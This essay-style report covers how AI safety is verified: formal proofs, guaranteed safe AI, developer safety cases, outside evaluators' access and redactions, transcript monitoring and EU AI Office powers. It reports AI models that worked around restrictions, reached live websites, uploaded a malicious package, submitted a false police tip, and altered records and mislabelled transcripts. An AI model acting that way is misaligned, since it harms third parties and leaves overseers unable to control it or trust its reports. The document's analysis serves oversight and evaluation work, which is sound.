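The proof depends on how the program runs. If €4,500 has already been paid and two requests for €400 arrive together, a program that checks both before paying either will approve both, bringing the total to €5,300. The engineers have to show that the program handles one request at a time, that every payment passes through it, and that the agent cannot alter the program or the list.

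The operating system has to enforce that separation, and proofs exist here too. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of C, behaves as its specification requires. The proof took about 20 person-years and assumed, among other things, that the hardware works correctly.

The proof doesn't show that the payments are sensible. The agent could still pay the wrong approved supplier €5,000 on each of 250 working days, a total of €1.25 million. But the proof gives the company and its insurer a firm upper limit on the loss, which no test of the model could. The limits are weaker for agents with broader tools. For example, a rule about which folders a coding agent may change doesn't ensure that the code it writes there is safe to run.

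A false assumption about the surroundings can make such a proof irrelevant, as with the drone. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they were in a simulation with no internet access. A proof about the test software would not have helped if it assumed there was no connection. A simple monitor could have tested this assumption by trying to reach an outside address before each test, and cancelled the test if the attempt succeeded.

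### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world, and not only about the limits in its software. They call the approach "guaranteed safe AI". It has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.
- The safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
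- The verifier produces a guarantee, such as a proof certificate, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

Write *W* for the set of world models that the assessors consider possible and ε for the accepted risk. A guarantee then has the form:

For every *w* in *W*, Pr(the system violates the specification, given *w*) ≤ ε

In the strongest version, the verifier proves that no violation can occur. If nobody can find such a proof, a sound upper limit on the probability of a violation also counts under the definition, as does an estimate of that limit that converges as computing time increases. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and overstate the danger where it is inexact. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society choose the acceptable risk through collective deliberation.

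The drone comes close to this design. Its world model is a set of equations for how aircraft move, the specification requires 100 metres of separation, and a verifier can calculate which positions the aircraft could reach.

The paper argues that testing is not enough, and gives bridges as an example. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The paper also considers a self-driving car that covers a million miles without an intervention. That record supports a claim of less than one failure per million miles with only 63% confidence. If other drivers start to behave more aggressively around such cars, the old record may no longer apply.

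Critics mostly object to the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs concern symbols, and that strong guarantees about the physical world would need better models and data than anyone can obtain. Suppose a verifier proves a risk of at most one in a million for every model in *W*, but the assessors think there is a 2% chance that the world behaves like none of them. The earlier method of adding up doubts then gives a total bound of 2.0001%, which a better proof would hardly lower.

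The proposal responds by making the world model deliberately pessimistic. A model of road traffic need not predict each driver if it allows for everything a driver could physically do. This works for separation distances, where the worst case is still manageable, but it works badly for a chatbot. Almost any useful answer could lead to harm if the reader may do anything with it, so a verifier that assumed the worst would block nearly every answer.

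The specification raises a similar difficulty, as Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest defining harm separately for each context or using several specifications at once. Either approach would help in settings such as a power grid, where engineers already have limits on voltage and load, but a general-purpose model has no fixed context for which to define harm.

The size of the models may be less of an obstacle than it seems. If a large model submits each plan with a certificate that the plan is safe, a small program can check the certificate, as it can with certificates for neural networks. The verifier then does not have to analyse the model's weights. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, where Dalrymple worked, started a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI based on this idea.

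Progress since 2024 has been greatest on narrow systems. Geng and colleagues derived bounds for a one-tenth-scale racing car by combining a model of motion, a specification and a limit on perception errors, much as the proposal describes. Results from the annual contest show that verifiers have also improved quickly. For large language models, the working proofs concern a different property, namely which model produced a text. Solberg's system can prove this, but it cannot prove that the text is harmless.

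The proposal is therefore a convincing way to design systems whose surroundings engineers can describe. But its central requirement is a world model that covers everything relevant, which does not yet exist for a chatbot used by the public.

### Developers' safety cases

Developers of the largest models have begun to combine different kinds of evidence to argue for safety. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning should continue only if it has structured safety documentation. Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

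By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and reviews for each stage of a model's life. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes research in isolated environments, then use by staff under close monitoring, then release. OpenAI trains its most advanced models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

An auditor can test the 35-second claim. If OpenAI gave 300 stop orders at unannounced times and every job stopped in time, the record would support a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The claim "This model is aligned well enough for staff to use" can't be measured this way, so someone has to break it down into claims that evidence can support.

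OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research, an organisation that studies whether AI systems deceive the people in charge of them, is an attempt to do that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo is to assess:

1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
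3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If monitors miss most attempts, months of internal use without an alarm are weak evidence that no attempt occurred. The assessors should measure how many known cases the monitors catch before they give any weight to the lack of alarms.

### What outside evaluators see and publish

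A safety case written by the developer needs reviewers who can check the evidence behind it. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed such evidence at Anthropic, with more access over time.

For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR could also query the model for ten business days and read its visible reasoning. Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR approved the final text.

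METR's assessment, published on 5 November, was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

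METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. On one benchmark index, METR estimated that scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The confidence interval covers only statistical error within one analysis, not the uncertainty from choosing that analysis, so a reader who saw only the interval would be too confident in the estimate.

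Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report states that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

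That reason is plausible, but the public has to take METR's word that the evidence supports the conclusion. METR could at least publish a hash of the complete report, so that a court or regulator who later received a copy could confirm that it matched the original.

An earlier disagreement shows that outside access can reveal differences between a developer's public and private claims. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public wording was consistent with that figure but conveyed much more certainty than the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026),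 METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR had also published criticism earlier, in May 2026, when it found that a February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey whose sample was too small and whose questions were too coarse (METR, 2026). An evaluator that can publish such findings is more useful than one that can only advise the company.

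On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. The interpretability company Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo and the nonprofit research lab Transluce have published detailed terms. The table compares these terms with METR's two assessments at Anthropic.

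| Assessment | Access | Developer's control over the text | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, September | Company data, one interview, ten business days with the model | Could review and edit | Anthropic, with METR's approval |
| METR at Anthropic, November | Internal data and about fifteen interviews over eleven weeks | Could redact non-public information | METR |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, for four months | Can request redactions of confidential information | Apollo |
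| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models and selected internal tests, for six weeks from early December | Can request redactions and bars results on internal-only models | Transluce |

Some of the terms affect what the evidence can establish. Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, including those about internal-only models. The public will get results only for released models. The assessors could therefore find a serious fault in an unreleased model and report it to the committee without the public learning of it.

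Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators the same access as an employee. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation.

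If Meinke is right, Apollo could comment on the first of its four claims, but only for that part of that model's training. It would have little basis for the claim about internal use. A report that stated its scope precisely would still be useful, but OpenAI could not cite it to support the whole safety case.

Any such assessment also goes out of date when the developer trains the next model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* tried to reduce this problem by assessing companies instead of single models, and METR planned to repeat the exercise regularly. Findings about how a company monitors its agents may still hold after a particular model is replaced, but not after the monitoring changes.

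### Records that nobody examined in time

Developers often have more records than they can read. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic scanned that many transcripts for other cases after the attacks on real systems during testing. It found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. In one, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

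A person who read one transcript a minute would need about 4,000 working years to read 480 million transcripts. A program can search them much faster, but with a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, it would flag about 48,000 harmless transcripts along with the four incidents.

A search also finds only what its designers thought to look for. On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

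In one of the cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The site's operators marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", *Fortune* and *The Business Times* reported in October.

An evaluation transcript normally records each action an agent takes, so it probably contained evidence of the false tip from the moment the model sent it. Even a complete and unaltered log would have made no difference during those two months, because nobody had searched it for the right thing. A search for models that had reached the internet unexpectedly might well have missed a test that allowed internet access.

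An auditor should therefore ask how quickly a developer notices problems, as well as whether it keeps logs. The auditor can measure this by placing invented incidents among the stored transcripts without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers find 93 of 100 within a day, the exact binomial bound gives 95% confidence that they would fail to find that quickly no more than about 13% of similar incidents. The result would be weak evidence about kinds of incident that the auditor had not thought to invent.

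Checking actions before they take effect avoids the delay. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it flags either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Stopping a false police tip sent through permitted internet access would require a different check, such as a rule that a person must approve every form an agent submits to a public authority.

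The records must also come from software that the agent cannot change. In simulated case studies, Anthropic observed agents altering records and mislabelling transcripts, so an agent's own account of its work is weaker evidence than an independent log.

### The AI Office and the choice of what counts as safe

In the European Union, outside scrutiny of general-purpose models no longer depends only on the developer's consent. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models through its AI Office. Article 91 lets it demand documentation. If the documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the model, including its source code. Article 93 lets it request corrective measures, up to withdrawal of the model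 from the market. Fines can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers are stronger than a voluntary evaluator's, because a provider cannot answer a formal demand by narrowing the scope of a pilot. But the AI Office must protect trade secrets, so the public may see no more of the evidence than it does now. Expertise is also scarce, and METR both assesses the developers and provides technical assistance to the AI Office.

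Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access alone leaves a deeper problem, which is that the AI Office checks developers against their own ideas of what is safe, and these may differ. Providers can demonstrate compliance through a voluntary code of practice, which often asks them to justify criteria they set themselves.

In the tests of dangerous abilities described in OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra, the model sometimes refused a task. OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, as if the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 30 of 100 tasks, fails 20 and refuses 50. Counting refusals as successes gives a score of 80%, counting them as failures gives 30%, and leaving them out gives 60%. OpenAI's rule is the cautious choice for deciding whether a model is dangerous, but it rests on the judgment that underestimating the model's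 abilities is worse than overestimating them.

The same document reports that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. OpenAI released the model anyway and treated its alignment as the main safeguard. Better measurements could show how much harder monitoring had become, but deciding how much loss of monitoring is acceptable requires a judgement about risk to other people.

Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the points in a model's life where such judgements arise. Providers would have to state what they decided at each point and why, but no particular decision would be required. This would make providers easier to compare, and it would avoid setting a standard that may soon be out of date. A provider could still disclose a poor choice and keep to it.

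The AI Office would still have to form its own view. It would need the underlying results as well as the explanation, because its staff could not tell from the published 80% alone whether the model had completed 80 dangerous tasks or none. If they had the outcome of each of the 100 tasks, they could calculate the score under all three rules in a few minutes.
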